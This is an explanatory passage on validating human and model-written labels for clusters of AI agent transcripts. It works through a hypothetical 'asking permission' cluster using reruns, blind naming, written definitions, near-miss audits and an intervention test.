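Suppose a company clusters 40,000 transcripts of agents that do office work on a computer. Cluster 31 has 640 members. In the ten transcripts nearest its centre, the agent asks the user to confirm before deleting files. A language model names the cluster "asking permission before risky actions", and a safety team wants to report that the agents are cautious.

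The company repeats the clustering five times with new random starts. Each run produces a cluster that closely matches cluster 31, with an average Jaccard index of 0.82, so the team keeps cluster 31.

**Random groups and blind naming.** Four people each try to name 12 groups: cluster 31, six other clusters and five random groups. Each person reads a separate random sample of 20 transcripts per group. On the random groups, they give a name in 7 of 20 cases (35%) and otherwise answer "no clear meaning". All four name cluster 31. If each had a 35% chance of naming it, as with a random group, and they judged independently, all four would name it only 1.5% of the time (0.35^4). Their names are "checks with the user", "asks which option the user wants", "requests confirmation" and "asks before deleting things". All four describe the agent asking something, but only one mentions anything risky.

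The team defines the label as "the agent stops and asks the user to choose or confirm before its next action." This definition excludes requests for a missing password and offers of further help once the task is done. The team also decides to record separately whether the next action would be hard to undo, because the original name depends on it.

To check a label, two people read 60 new random members of its cluster and 60 transcripts from the three nearest clusters, without knowing which are which. They agree on 110 of the 120 (kappa 0.83) and settle the rest by discussion.

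| | Fits the definition | Next action also hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members of cluster 31 | 54 (90%) | 21 (35%) |
| 60 near misses | 5 (8%) | not recorded |

The definition fits most of the cluster and few of its neighbours. The 90% estimate is based on 60 transcripts and has a 95% interval from 80% to 95%. The original name, "Risky actions", fits only about a third of the members, so it doesn't describe the whole cluster.

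The name might still be right about why the agent asks when an action really is risky. To test this with an intervention, the team takes 40 such tasks from the cluster and runs each in three versions. The agent asks in 34 of the unchanged tasks, in 32 when the instructions add that everything can be restored from a backup, and in 9 when they specify exactly which files or settings to change. If risk were the main reason for asking, the backup should have made a large difference. The drop to 9 suggests that unclear instructions matter more, but this evidence is weaker because an exact instruction also amounts to permission. With only 40 tasks, the team could also miss a moderate effect of risk.

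The team publishes the final label, "stops to ask the user to choose or confirm before acting", with its definition, the counts of 54 out of 60 and 5 out of 60, and a note that the action was hard to undo in about a third of cases. The team doesn't claim that the agents are cautious. To state how often agents ask such questions overall, it would also have to read a random sample from outside the cluster, because the near misses came only from neighbouring clusters.

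### What to do on a small budget

At two minutes per transcript, the four people in this example spent 32 hours naming the 12 groups, and the two auditors spent 8 hours checking a single label. Few projects could do that for hundreds of clusters.

The most useful check for the time it takes is a random audit against a written definition. One person can read 20 unseen members and 20 near misses in 80 minutes, and is very likely to catch any large error. If 30% of a cluster doesn't fit its label, the chance that 20 random members all fit is 0.08%. Rerunning the algorithm usually takes little compute and almost no human time, so there is seldom a good reason to skip it. The auditor should also write down a name for the cluster before looking at the suggested one. This is a poor substitute for having four people name it independently, but it takes almost no extra time.

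The other steps depend on what the researchers want to claim. Random groups matter most when researchers claim that people find a certain share of the clusters meaningful. Interventions matter for labels about causes, motives or effects. If there are too many labels to audit, it makes sense to check every label that supports a conclusion, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many are bad.

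The evidence for these steps is uneven. Ying and colleagues showed that labels written after reading the documents do better than labels written from word lists, but Cuervo and colleagues didn't compare labels with and without written exclusions, so the case for writing exclusions rests mostly on common sense. McCann's discrimination scoring would be the most direct near-miss test for features, but McCann reports no results on real features. None of these studies applied all seven steps to the same clusters of model behavior, so we can't tell from them how many bad labels the whole procedure would catch or how many good ones it would reject.
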